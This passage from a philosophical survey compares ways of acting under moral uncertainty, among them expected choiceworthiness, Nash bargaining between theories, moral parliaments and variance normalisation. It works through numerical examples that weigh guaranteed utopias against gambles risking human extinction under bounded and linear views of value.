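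However, expected utility also explains why people sensibly insure their homes when they have well under a 1% chance of claiming. Greaves and Ord therefore favour a fix limited to tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, and they argue that their own cases are more like insurance. A fair-minded person should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view. The advice is also not repugnant, because most people already think human extinction would be very bad and have at most a mild preference against settling space.

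The point about credence carries over to the bounded and linear views, since 1% is a modest credence in the linear view too, but the comparison with buying insurance does not. In the extinction case the total view supports caution, whereas in the running example the linear view supports choosing a gamble that almost certainly ends in extinction over a guaranteed utopia. With k = 1 and 1% credence in the linear view, a one in a billion billion chance of a best feasible future is enough to favor the gamble.

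The advice also hardly changes with the person's credence in the linear view. If arguments lowered that credence from 50% to one in a million, the break-even chance would still be below 10⁻¹⁴. The forum post *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that this is less surprising than it looks, because someone who might care about a thing hugely, and might care about it only up to a point, should in expectation care about it a lot. This is fair as long as both amounts of caring are measured on the same scale. With k = 10⁻²⁰, the two amounts would be equal for a best feasible future.

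Part of the takeover is harmless. In a choice between a guaranteed future of 100 s and a guaranteed future of a million s, the linear view decides and almost nobody should mind, since the difference on the bounded view is far too small to notice. The takeover is a problem when the person has to risk the first few s, where nearly all the bounded value lies. So the result is a reason not to apply the rule without any limit to such risks, with k near 1. It gives much less reason to ignore the linear view when only distant resources are at stake.

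### The Repugnant Conclusion again

Greaves and Ord apply their argument to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, someone with a little credence in the total view seems bound to prefer some vast population of lives barely worth living, even if she thinks the Repugnant Conclusion is almost certainly false. The blended critical level softens this result by requiring the lives to be at least slightly above that level. But if she gives most of her critical-level credence to the total view, the blended level is close to zero and the requirement makes little difference. Putting the theories on a structural scale doesn't help either, because the Repugnant Conclusion concerns populations of unlimited size.

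Greaves and Ord offer a partial defence. On most rival theories the happy population is only modestly better, while on the total view there is no limit to how much better the vast one can be. They therefore argue that preferring the vast population under uncertainty is more plausible than believing the Repugnant Conclusion outright. They concede that this case resembles Pascal's Mugging and that it is reasonable to count it against their rule.

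Rejecting the rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when a choice leaves enough lives unaffected, average and variable value views come to agree with a critical-level view whose critical level is the average well-being of those lives. They estimate that there have been at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ such lives, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs.

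In their numerical example, ten billion people are alive today, and 10¹⁷ more will live, with twice the well-being, if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe that has a 50% chance of happening. There are also 10²⁰ unaffected lives, with an average well-being of zero. On the average view, cutting the risk by one in a billion is then worth about 2% of the present generation's well-being, almost exactly the same as on the critical-level view. Without the unaffected lives, it would be worth about two billionths. So even someone certain of the average view may have to base their choice on the number of future lives at stake.

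This is similar to, but more precise than, Moorhouse and MacAskill's point that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe gives nearly linear advice. A bounded view can avoid giving such advice by capping only the value humanity contributes. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a similar restriction, under which agents evaluate only the part of the world they could still affect. They object that two people at different times, with the same theory and information, can then end up with an outcome that both rank below one they could have had. A cap on everything humanity ever does, past and future, avoids this conflict, because every human agent adds up the same total. Its defenders still have to explain why a happy life should add less value if humans have already lived many like it, but not if the same number of aliens have.

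## 2019 to 2025: Bargaining between theories within one person

The linear view takes over in Greaves and Ord's cases because maximising expected choiceworthiness adds values together, and one large enough number can outweigh the rest of a sum. By contrast, if we score each possible deal between two people by multiplying their gains, then measuring one person's gains in units a tenth of the size multiplies every score by ten and leaves the ranking of deals unchanged. The mathematician John Nash proposed this way of predicting bargains in 1950. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, applied it to moral theories, treating them as players in a negotiation.

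The score depends on a fallback d (economists call it the disagreement point), which is what happens if the players fail to agree. For someone with credence c in the linear view and 1 − c in the bounded view, an option A scores

N(A) = [b(A) − b(d)]^(1−c) × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(d)]^c,

where b and ℓ are the option's expected values on the bounded and linear views. She considers only options at least as good as the fallback on both views and picks the one with the highest score.

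Nash's original version has no credences. He proved that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. Changing the units or zero point of a player's values must not change the result. No other available deal may be better for one player and at least as good for the rest. Players in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a deal that the players wouldn't have chosen must not change the result. The first condition matters most here because it means nobody has to find an exchange rate between the theories. Multiplying the linear view's values by any positive k multiplies every score by k^c, so the ranking of deals stays the same.

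The bargaining rule maximises the credence-weighted average of the logarithm of each theory's gain. On either theory, a rise from a billionth to two billionths of the possible gain therefore counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 of it.

### Dividing the resources

Suppose someone can decide how humanity uses all of its resources, which the running example puts at R = 10²⁰ times the saturation scale s. Suppose also that the two views favour different uses, and that the use each favours is worthless on the other. If there is no agreement, humanity goes extinct, which has value 0 on both views. If x resources go to the use that the bounded view favours and the rest to the other, the highest score comes where

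exp(x/s) − 1 = (R − x/s) × (1 − c)/c.

At equal credence, the bounded share x is about 46s, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the total. The bounded value is then within about 10⁻²⁰ of its ceiling, and the rest of the total goes to the use the linear view favours. Credence hardly affects this split. The bounded share rises to 51s with 1% credence in the linear view and falls to 41s with 99%.

Other solutions from bargaining theory give much the same division. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops Nash's condition about removing options and gives each player the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The bounded theory's share is then about 42s whatever the credences are. Another solution, from the economist Ehud Kalai, fixes the ratio between the players' gains. This requires a common unit, which brings back the problem of choosing k.

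### Taking or refusing a gamble

Now suppose that she must either accept a guaranteed common-sense utopia or take a gamble with a chance p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. The fallback is again extinction, and she can't choose at random between the two. The gamble is worth p on both views, so its score is also p. The break-even chance is therefore the utopia's score,

0.8^(1−c) × (1.6 × 10⁻²⁰)^c.

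The table compares it with the results of maximising expected choiceworthiness when the two views match at small gains (k = 1) or at the best feasible future (k = 10⁻²⁰).

| Credence in the linear view | Bargaining | Matched at small gains | Matched at the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.51 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.79 |
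| One in a million | 0.80 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.80 |

Bargaining gives the weighted geometric mean of the two views' own break-even chances, while matching at the best feasible future gives the ordinary weighted mean. Because the linear view's break-even chance is nearly zero, each extra percentage point of credence in that view cuts the geometric mean by more than a third. Under bargaining, the utopia counts as mostly-great only if credence in the linear view is below about 1.04%, and the opening gamble, which has a 0.001% chance of success, beats the utopia once that credence passes about 25%.

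The two cases differ because only the first has a good compromise. Giving 46s to one use and the rest to the other achieves nearly all the possible value on both views, so both gains are close to 1, and raising them to the power of the credences leaves them close to 1. In the second case, the utopia has almost no value on the linear view and a long-shot gamble has almost none on the bounded view, so the credences determine how heavily the near-zero gain counts. The rule therefore sets a very demanding standard for risking extinction but leaves almost no conflict over how to share out galaxies.

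Bargaining doesn't use an exchange rate between the theories, but the size of the universe still affects the gamble. If humanity's reach were a billion times larger, the break-even chance would fall by a factor of about 32,000 with equal credence in the two views. With 1% credence in the linear view, it would fall only from 0.51 to 0.41.

### What happens without an agreement

Using extinction as the fallback if bargaining fails needs a defence, even though it seems natural. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They suggest several candidates, such as doing nothing or combining the worst available result on each theory, and look for one that gives sensible advice.

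The break-even chance for the gamble depends heavily on the choice of fallback. At equal credence, it rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.34 if the fallback is a dystopia with value −1 on both views, and to 0.40 if the dystopia has value −1,000 on both. Averaging the two views also gives 0.40 when they match at the best feasible future. The results agree because the utopia and the gamble are both large gains over such a bad fallback on either view, and the logarithm is almost a straight line over the relatively short distance between them.

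A fallback that is bad on only one view can produce the fanaticism that bargaining was supposed to prevent. For example, suppose the fallback is a miserable civilisation the size of one solar system. Its value might be −100 on a bounded view that gives suffering extra weight, but about −10⁻¹⁸ on the linear view, where anything that small barely matters. A person with only 1% credence in the linear view should then take the 0.001% gamble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, in general, a low-credence theory can win outright when failure to agree would be far worse on the other theory and only slightly worse on its own, because the player with more credence then has a very weak bargaining position. They can't tell whether real cases meet this condition, since that depends on the fallback.

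Using each theory's worst available result as the fallback causes a different problem. In the choice between the utopia and the gamble, the gamble is the worst option on the bounded view and the utopia is the worst on the linear view. Each option therefore gives one theory no gain, so both options score zero. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid such ties by allowing a person to choose at random. They prove that, with two options and this fallback, the best lottery gives each theory's preferred option a probability equal to the person's credence in that theory. Someone with equal credence in both would toss a coin between the guaranteed utopia and the gamble, which almost certainly ends in extinction.

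Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach. In another of their examples, James has a fixed sum for charity and can't decide between theories that favour relieving poverty and theories that favour helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. The bargaining rule allows a split, but it ranks tossing a weighted coin and sending the whole sum to one cause equally highly, because it depends only on each theory's expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin. A coin toss is also hard to see as a compromise when one outcome is extinction.

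### Voting as if by lottery

In Newberry and Ord's version of the moral parliament, the delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. They then vote as in Bostrom's parliament, believing that a lottery weighted by votes will decide, although the option with the most votes actually wins. Newberry and Ord call the lottery rule proportional-chances voting.

Suppose a parliament has 70 delegates for the bounded view and 30 for the linear one, and one plan falls between the utopia and a 50% gamble.

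| Option | Bounded value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed utopia | 0.80 | about 0 |
| 50% chance of a best feasible future, otherwise extinction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle plan: 30% best feasible future, 60% utopia, 10% extinction | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Expected result of the lottery if there is no deal | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The middle plan is better than the lottery on both views, so all 100 delegates have reason to vote for it. In a plain majority vote, the bounded delegates would have chosen the utopia.

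Without a middle plan, the delegates have nothing to negotiate. The bounded delegates vote for the utopia, the linear delegates vote for the gamble, and the larger group wins. The break-even chance is then 0.8 when the linear view has less than half the credence, and 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ when it has more. Newberry and Ord also concede that their parliament, like Lockhart's principle, can give circular advice across several choices, which they regard as a major theoretical defect.

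### Shares in proportion to credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start from the common practice of splitting donations when in doubt about where to give. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her money in proportion to her credences, and they note that some large donors appear to do this with billions of dollars. Maximising expected choiceworthiness rarely supports such a split. If Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, and each theory rates its favoured charity five times as good per dollar as the other, she maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to deworming.

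They argue that moral uncertainty is more like a disagreement between people than a bet. People who disagree look for a fair compromise, and giving each theory influence in proportion to one's credence in it seems to be one. But a literal division can be wasteful. In another of their cases, one of Jane's theories favours funding fertility treatment and the other favours funding contraception, so equal donations to each cancel out. Both theories value malaria nets, though less than their favourite causes, so Jane should clearly buy nets instead.

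Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore let the theories trade, an idea that Plant (2022) had explored in *Wheeling and dealing*. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares or make contracts, and the fallback is what each would do alone. If any contracts would benefit both, the original Nash product, without credences as exponents, determines which one they make. With fertility and contraception at 10 points each and nets at 3, spending everything on nets takes both theories from 0 to 3. The fallback follows from who owns what, a justification that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's candidates lack.

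But the new fallback greatly changes how the universe is divided. When the fallback was extinction, the linear view got practically everything. Now, with 1% credence in the linear view, its representative owns 10¹⁸ s and the bounded representative owns the other 99%. The bounded representative gains almost nothing from resources beyond about the first 50 s, but the linear representative has nothing to offer in exchange for them. No contract would benefit both, so the full 99% goes to the bounded view's preferred use. If bounded value stopped rising altogether at some point, the bounded representative would be indifferent to how the surplus was used, and Kaczmarek and colleagues count either use as appropriate in such cases.

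The bounded representative can trade away its surplus if the linear representative has something to offer in return. Suppose credence is split equally between the two views, and a project would double humanity's reach at a 1% risk of immediate extinction. Each representative has a 50% chance of deciding whether the project goes ahead. Without a deal, the expected value is 0.995 on the bounded view and about 0.745 on the linear view. If they agree to drop the project and the bounded representative hands over all but 50s, both values rise to very nearly 1.

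When a person has to choose a single option, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. In one example, a person with 10% credence that she should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery after the representatives have made any contracts. For the utopia and the gamble, that again means following the view with more than half the credence.

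### Counting theories

Acting on one's favourite theory fails because the verdict depends on how finely a person divides her theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule avoids this problem for exact copies. If she splits a theory with 60% credence into two identical theories with 30% each, the score doesn't change, because g^0.3 × g^0.3 = g^0.6 for any gain g. Small differences between the copies also matter little, at least when resources are divisible. Suppose she has 40% credence in the linear view and spreads the other 60% evenly over a hundred bounded views that favour the same use, with saturation scales from s to 100s. The bounded share rises to about 3,800s, which is still only 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the total.

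The version without exponents doesn't have this protection. Suppose two representatives are dividing the benefits of a contract, and the bounded one gains x while the linear one gains 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is highest when each gains a half. If the person now decides that her linear view is two almost identical theories, the product becomes x(1 − x)², and the bounded representative gains only a third. The difference between the two versions therefore matters here, though Kaczmarek and colleagues call it unimportant for their purposes. Using credences as exponents would fix the problem.

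### One decision or two

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most serious objection is that the advice depends on how a person groups her decisions. In their example, Jenny has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing the risk of extinction or to supporting homeless people. Each pair of numbers below gives the value on the utilitarian theory, then on the common-sense one.

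| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the two decisions together, with the worst of the undominated results on each theory as the fallback, she lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk. This is nearly the best outcome on both theories. If she considers them separately, each decision has only two options, and under the bargaining rule she tosses a coin for each. She could end up killing someone and supporting homeless people, which both theories rank below letting two die and reducing extinction risk.

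Bargaining between bounded and linear views depends heavily on which decisions are grouped together. The deal over the risky project works only if the representatives discuss the project and the galaxies together. If a person decides on the project this year and leaves the galaxies to later generations, the bounded representative has nothing to offer in return.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that decisions can be grouped in a principled way, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both questions at once, so she should, but she needn't plan the rest of her life, since nobody can decide on such a plan today. Kaczmarek and colleagues also say that rules which rescale theories before averaging them have a similar problem.

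This answers the arbitrariness objection fairly well for Jenny, but it is less convincing for the long-run future. A person who got better at planning would receive different moral advice, even though her credences and the outcomes had not changed. The trades that make bargaining attractive here also involve resources that no one alive can commit. And a decision about extinction risk would often be a single choice between two options, the case where bargaining works worst.

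### How much is at stake

Bargaining can also be insensitive to stakes that seem important. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% that it is as bad as cannibalism, and who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems appropriate for her to avoid meat. But if meat and vegetables are her only options, and the fallback is the worst result on each theory, the rule selects meat with 60% probability. Similarly, with 1% credence in the linear view, the rule selects the gamble with 1% probability, whether the gamble's chance of success is one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

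They reply that the rule does respond to how much a choice matters relative to other choices under the same theory, which shows up once there are more options or several issues. The bargain goes against Jenny's utilitarian theory on killing, where little is at stake under that theory, and in its favor on extinction risk. The rule can't account for differences in stakes between theories, because the method is designed to remove that comparison.

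Bargaining ignores how the stakes compare between theories, which is an advantage if the comparison has no meaning or leads to fanaticism. Another of their characters, Heiyau, is almost sure that insects don't feel anything, but there are about 10¹⁹ of them, so under expected choiceworthiness she could spend her life trying to reduce their suffering. Under bargaining, multiplying the stakes on the theory that insects matter would make no difference. But someone who thinks that saving a life today has the same value on the bounded and linear views has good reason to compare the stakes, and bargaining ignores that comparison too.

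In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024), leaves the question open. Both compare bargaining with a version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that rescales theories by the spread of their values. This version also needs no prior agreement on a common unit and, unlike bargaining, doesn't favour a coin toss over both of the options it mixes.

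## 2020: Giving every theory the same variance

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with an approach that keeps the credence-weighted sum but first rescales each theory by how widely its values are spread. Range normalisation measures that spread using only the best and worst options, while variance normalisation uses every option. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the main arguments for variance normalisation in a 2013 manuscript, *Geometric Reasons for Normalising Variance to Aggregate Preferences*, and MacAskill developed the idea in his doctoral thesis. The fullest statement is in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*.

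To use the method, a person gives each option i a weight mᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. For each theory she then works out

μ = Σ mᵢ·v(i) and σ² = Σ mᵢ·[v(i) − μ]²,

where v is the theory's choiceworthiness function, μ is its mean and σ² is its variance. The rescaled value of an option A is

n(A) = [v(A) − μ] / σ.

Every theory now has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1. The resulting values are z-scores, which statisticians use to compare quantities measured in different units. Subtracting the mean adds the same constant to every option, so it changes no choice and only σ matters. The exchange rate between the bounded and linear views is the bounded view's σ divided by the linear view's σ.

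### The rarer the best future, the more the linear view counts

The published method measures spread over the options a person might face, but its effect is easier to see with a set of futures. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 0.20 to extinction, q to a best feasible future, and the remaining 0.80 − q to a common-sense utopia. On the bounded view, these are worth 0, 1 and 0.8 respectively. On the linear view, with the best feasible future set at 1, the utopia is worth almost nothing.

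If q is 1%, the standard deviation is 0.32 on the bounded view and 0.0995 on the linear one. In standard deviations above extinction, the utopia is worth 2.49 on the bounded view and about 0 on the linear view, while a best feasible future is worth 3.11 and 10.05 respectively. At equal credence, the break-even chance for the utopia is 2.49/(3.11 + 10.05), or about 0.19.

If q is 0.01%, the bounded view's standard deviation hardly changes, but the linear view's falls to 0.01. A best feasible future is then worth 100 units on the linear view, and the break-even chance drops to 0.024. The linear view's standard deviation is roughly the square root of q, so each hundredfold fall in q makes a best feasible future count ten times as much.

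| Chance of a best feasible future (q) | Break-even chance at 50% credence in the linear view | Break-even chance at 1% credence | Utopia is mostly-great if credence in the linear view is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0.01% | 0.024 | 0.60 | 1.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.00008 | 0.008 | 0.006% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, so 0.01% is the natural value for q. The resulting standard is much stricter than the one from range normalisation over the same futures, which counts the utopia as mostly-great up to a credence of 37.5%. It is close to the limit of about 1% under bargaining with extinction as the fallback.

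Under this method, a person who becomes more pessimistic about reaching the best future becomes more willing to gamble for it, which seems odd. This happens because on the linear view nearly all the futures she expects are equally worthless, so the method concentrates all of that view's influence on the rare exception. But the rarer that future is, the less she can raise its probability. If she can double that probability, q, from 1% to 2%, the gain through the linear view is worth about 0.032, in units where a best feasible future is worth 1 on the bounded view. Doubling q from 0.01% to 0.02% is worth only 0.0032. Halving the risk of extinction is worth 0.08 on the bounded view in both cases. So as she becomes more pessimistic, the linear view has more influence over whether she takes a gamble with fixed odds, but less over whether she works to improve the odds she actually faces.

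### Why variance and not another statistic

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge rescaling methods by their principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what a person does. If every theory covers the same number of options, Sen's alternative to the range amounts to equalising the distance between the mean and the worst option. The alternative Sepielli mentioned equalises the distance between the best option and the mean.

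Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both the best-to-mean rule and the mean-to-worst rule because they treat a theory and its mirror image differently. Suppose one theory rates most options about equally good and a few terrible, and another reverses the sign of every value. Neither seems to deserve more influence than the other, but the best-to-mean rule favours the first and the mean-to-worst rule favours the second. The two theories have the same variance, and also the same range, mean absolute difference between two options drawn at random, and mean distance from the median option.

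The bounded and linear views are both lopsided in this way. In the example, the bounded view has most futures near its ceiling and extinction far below. On the linear view, most futures are near zero and the best one is far above. The choice of statistic therefore makes a very large difference. The table shows the utopia's break-even chance under each rule, at equal credence.

| Statistic that every theory shares | q = 1% | q = 0.01% |
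|---|---|---|
| Best option minus mean | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Range | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Variance | 0.19 | 0.024 |
| Mean absolute difference between two options | 0.057 | 0.0006 |
| Mean distance from the median | 0.047 | 0.0005 |
| Mean minus worst option | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

Equalizing variances does better than equalizing ranges when a person can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. Suppose the absolutist theory, which forbids lying, divides her options evenly into lies and non-lies, and that one standard deviation in the value of her options on the utilitarian theory is equivalent to 100 lives. Lying is then worse by 2 standard deviations on the absolutist theory, and saving a family of four is better by 0.04 on the utilitarian one. With 1% credence in the absolutist theory she should lie, but above about 2% she should tell the truth, and many people would find that threshold too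 low.

This case counts against the range but doesn't show whether variance is better than the mean absolute difference or the distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that intuitions are unclear on that question, so they offer two formal arguments.

The first argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that is indifferent between all options. It treats each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. With the three futures weighted equally, the bounded view is the point (0, 0.8, 1), and its nearest indifferent theory gives every future 0.6. The linear view is practically (0, 0, 1), and its nearest indifferent theory gives every future a third. The straight-line distances are 0.75 and 0.82, which are the two standard deviations multiplied by √3. This multiplier is the same for every theory, so making the distances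 equal is the same as making the variances equal.

Taking only the largest gap gives the range rule, and adding up the gaps along each coordinate gives the distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but they admit that their preference is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

The second argument uses the idea of voting power, a voter's chance of deciding an election when nothing is known about how the others will vote. Suppose a person has no idea how her credence will be divided among theories, and then adds a tiny amount of credence to a theory T. The chance that this reverses her ranking of options A and B is proportional to the gap between their values on T, since a larger gap can overturn a larger lead. If the ranking reverses, the improvement according to T is that same gap. The expected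 improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and the average squared gap between two options drawn at random is twice the variance. Counting only the chance of a reversal, and not the size of the gain, gives the mean absolute difference instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the gain should count, because deciding whether a million people die is more influence than deciding whether someone gets a pinprick.

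Variance is the only statistic that both arguments support, but the second argument assumes more ignorance than anyone has here. Its proof requires that, before T gets any extra credence, every option is equally likely to come out best. That isn't true of extinction and a common-sense utopia, because almost every theory anyone believes, including both the bounded and the linear view, ranks the utopia higher. The gap between those two futures accounts for nearly all the bounded view's variance. Most of the influence the method gives the bounded view therefore goes to a comparison on which the two views agree, and it has little influence where they disagree.

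The result is very different if the person leaves extinction out of the set. The utopia and the best feasible future differ in value by 0.2 on the bounded view and by 1 on the linear one, so the two views' standard deviations are in the ratio 0.2 to 1 whatever q is. The break-even chance at equal credence is then 0.67, and the utopia is mostly-great.

### Which futures to count, and with what weight

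This sensitivity to the set of options is a general feature of the method. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, worth 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on the other. Both theories have a variance of 54. If the person notices two ways of carrying out the fourth option and counts them separately, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. The second theory then has to be scaled down, even though nothing of moral importance has changed.

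They solve this by requiring a measure, a rule that gives each option a size. Dividing an option in two also divides its size, so the variance stays the same. The measure also lets the method handle infinitely many options, and many theories with no best or worst option, for which range normalisation over all possible options fails.

For the three futures, the measure is the set of chances 0.20, q and the remainder, and the result depends on each of them. With q at 0.01%, lowering the chance of extinction from 20% to 2% reduces the bounded view's standard deviation from 0.32 to 0.11. The method scales the bounded view up to compensate, and the break-even chance rises from 0.024 to 0.066.

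Weighting options, as the published method does, can also give a different answer from weighting futures. Suppose a person can do nothing, move one percentage point of probability from extinction to the utopia, or move one point from the utopia to a best feasible future. These options are worth 0, 0.008 and 0.002 on the bounded view, and 0, 0 and 0.01 on the linear one. If she weights the options equally and gives both theories the same variance, the break-even chance of the utopia at equal credence is about 0.46. It no longer depends on q, because the last two options move the same amount of probability.

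### If much larger universes were possible

The rarity of the best future has so far raised the linear view's weight, but adding futures that are both rarer and far better lowers it. Suppose the person also gives a small chance e to a future that uses 10⁴⁰ s, where s is the saturation scale. If the best feasible future uses 10²⁰ s and is worth 1, this new future is worth 10²⁰ on the linear view. Variance depends on the square of that value, so the new future adds e × 10⁴⁰ to the linear view's variance. It adds almost nothing to the bounded view's variance, because the best feasible future is already practically at the ceiling.

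| Chance of a future that uses 10⁴⁰ s | Standard deviation on the linear view | Break-even chance of the utopia at equal credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.024 |
| 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 | 0.61 |
| 10⁻³⁶ | 100 | 0.80 |
| One in a million | 10¹⁷ | 0.80 |

These figures keep q at 0.01%. A chance of one in 10⁴⁴ is enough to double the linear view's variance. If the chance is one in a million, the linear view has so little weight in choices about a universe of ordinary size that the utopia counts as mostly-great even for someone 99.99% sure of the linear view. This is close to the result of Dai's imagined trade between small and large universes, though no trade is involved here.

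The variance can also be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues note that an unbounded theory has a finite variance only if extreme values become unlikely quickly enough. For the linear view, the chance of a future has to fall faster than the square of its size rises. Suppose humanity's reach is 2s with a chance of 3/4, 4s with a chance of 3/16, 8s with a chance of 3/64, and so on, and that it uses all of it well. The expected size is only 3s, but each possibility adds 3s² to the average of the squared size, so the variance is infinite and the linear view has no weight in any finite choice. With the same probabilities, a rule that equalised expected value would still work.

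Anyone who uses variance normalisation therefore needs a good reason for her weights, especially those on the most extreme futures. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would take the weights from her fundamental prior, so that they don't change as she learns more, but leave open where that prior comes from. If consistency is the only rational constraint on priors, her prior is just a psychological fact about her, but if there are further constraints, it can be correct or mistaken.

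Neither answer helps much here. Hardly anyone has a definite prior for a future that uses 10⁴⁰ s, let alone one precise enough to distinguish 10⁻⁴⁴ from 10⁻³⁶. If there is a correct prior, nobody knows what it assigns to such futures. Two people with the same evidence and the same credence in the linear view could reasonably have break-even chances of 0.024 and 0.80.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, rejects the fundamental prior for a simpler reason. He finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her past credences. He also reports an objection from Marcus Pivato's review of the book by MacAskill and colleagues, which argued that they neither motivate nor justify their measure. This is partly fair, because MacAskill and colleagues explain why some measure is needed (without one, the number of ways to describe an option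 would affect the result) but give no reason to use any particular one.

A person could avoid all this by weighting only the options in front of her, and MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer this narrow version in their book. It is much easier to use, since nobody knows where an option ranks among all possible options. But MacAskill and Ord also co-wrote the 2020 paper, which favors the broad version, with one scale for all decisions. This overlap suggests that the considerations are evenly balanced.

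### News about morality

When there are only two options, the narrow version picks whichever one has more credence behind it, as Lockhart's rule does. Gustafsson shows that this can lead a person through a series of choices that is worse, in expectation, on every theory she believes possible.

Suppose someone has equal credence in the bounded and linear views, and knows that a new philosophical argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but not which one. If the argument favours the bounded view, she will have to choose between a guaranteed utopia and a 79% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. If it favours the linear view, she will have to choose between a guaranteed future that uses 49% of everything humanity can reach and a 50% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

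In the first choice, the utopia is slightly better on the bounded view, so the narrow rule selects it. In the second, the gamble is slightly better on the linear view, so the rule selects the gamble. The argument has a 60% chance of favouring whichever view is true. Her expected results are as follows.

| Plan | Expected value if the bounded view is true | Expected value if the linear view is true |
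|---|---|---|
| Follow the narrow rule in both choices | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Do the opposite in both choices | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Before hearing the argument, she can know that the narrow rule's plan is worse whichever view is true. Each comparison is made within one view, so she doesn't need to compare the two views' units.

In this example, the news determines which choice she faces, which is unusual. In Gustafsson's second case, chance determines this instead, and the news affects only her credences. The rule again leads to a plan that is worse on both theories.

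One possible reply is that she should choose a plan before the news and stick to it, applying variance normalisation to whole plans instead of single choices. Gustafsson objects that this would require her to ignore new evidence about which theory is true, and that it treats her situation at one moment as special for no clear reason. The objection is convincing if she never considered a plan, because nothing then ties her to the earlier moment, but less convincing if she made a plan that already covers what to do after each possible piece of news.

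The better reply is to use the broad version. If the exchange rate is the same in both choices, the rule chooses the plan with the highest credence-weighted sum of expected values. A plan that is worse on both views would have a lower sum, so the rule won't choose it. With the rate from the example where q is 1%, she takes the 79% gamble in the first choice and the guaranteed future in the second, which is the better plan. Gustafsson accepts that maximising expected moral value avoids his objection as long as the exchange rate stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. He adds that the approach might still be the best available for that reason.

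His argument still leaves a smaller use for variance normalisation. A person with no other way to choose an exchange rate could use it once to set one and then keep that rate. She would still need the prior that Gustafsson rejects, but she could treat it as part of an arbitrary choice instead of as evidence about how the theories compare. If she recalculated the rate whenever her view of the future changed, the objection would apply again.

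### Blindness to stakes

The method avoids swamping by giving all theories the same spread, so it can't take account of one theory having more at stake than another. Baker argues that this loss outweighs the benefit. He imagines someone who is evenly split between Singer's very demanding view of giving to strangers and Dudeism, a religion modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. It seems clear that she should put far more of her time and money into helping others than into bowling. But if she gives the two theories the same spread, Dudeism counts for as much as Singer's view.

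MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they recommend variance normalisation only for theories that have no common scale. If the two theories share a scale, and Singer's view really has more at stake on it, the person choosing should use that scale, and the problem doesn't arise. This fully answers Baker's example if the intuition that Singer's view has higher stakes is itself a comparison between the theories, and people who have that intuition presumably do think the theories are comparable. But on this reply, there is no protection against swamping wherever theories share a scale. If the bounded and linear views match for small gains, for example, the linear view would again determine nearly every choice about the far future.

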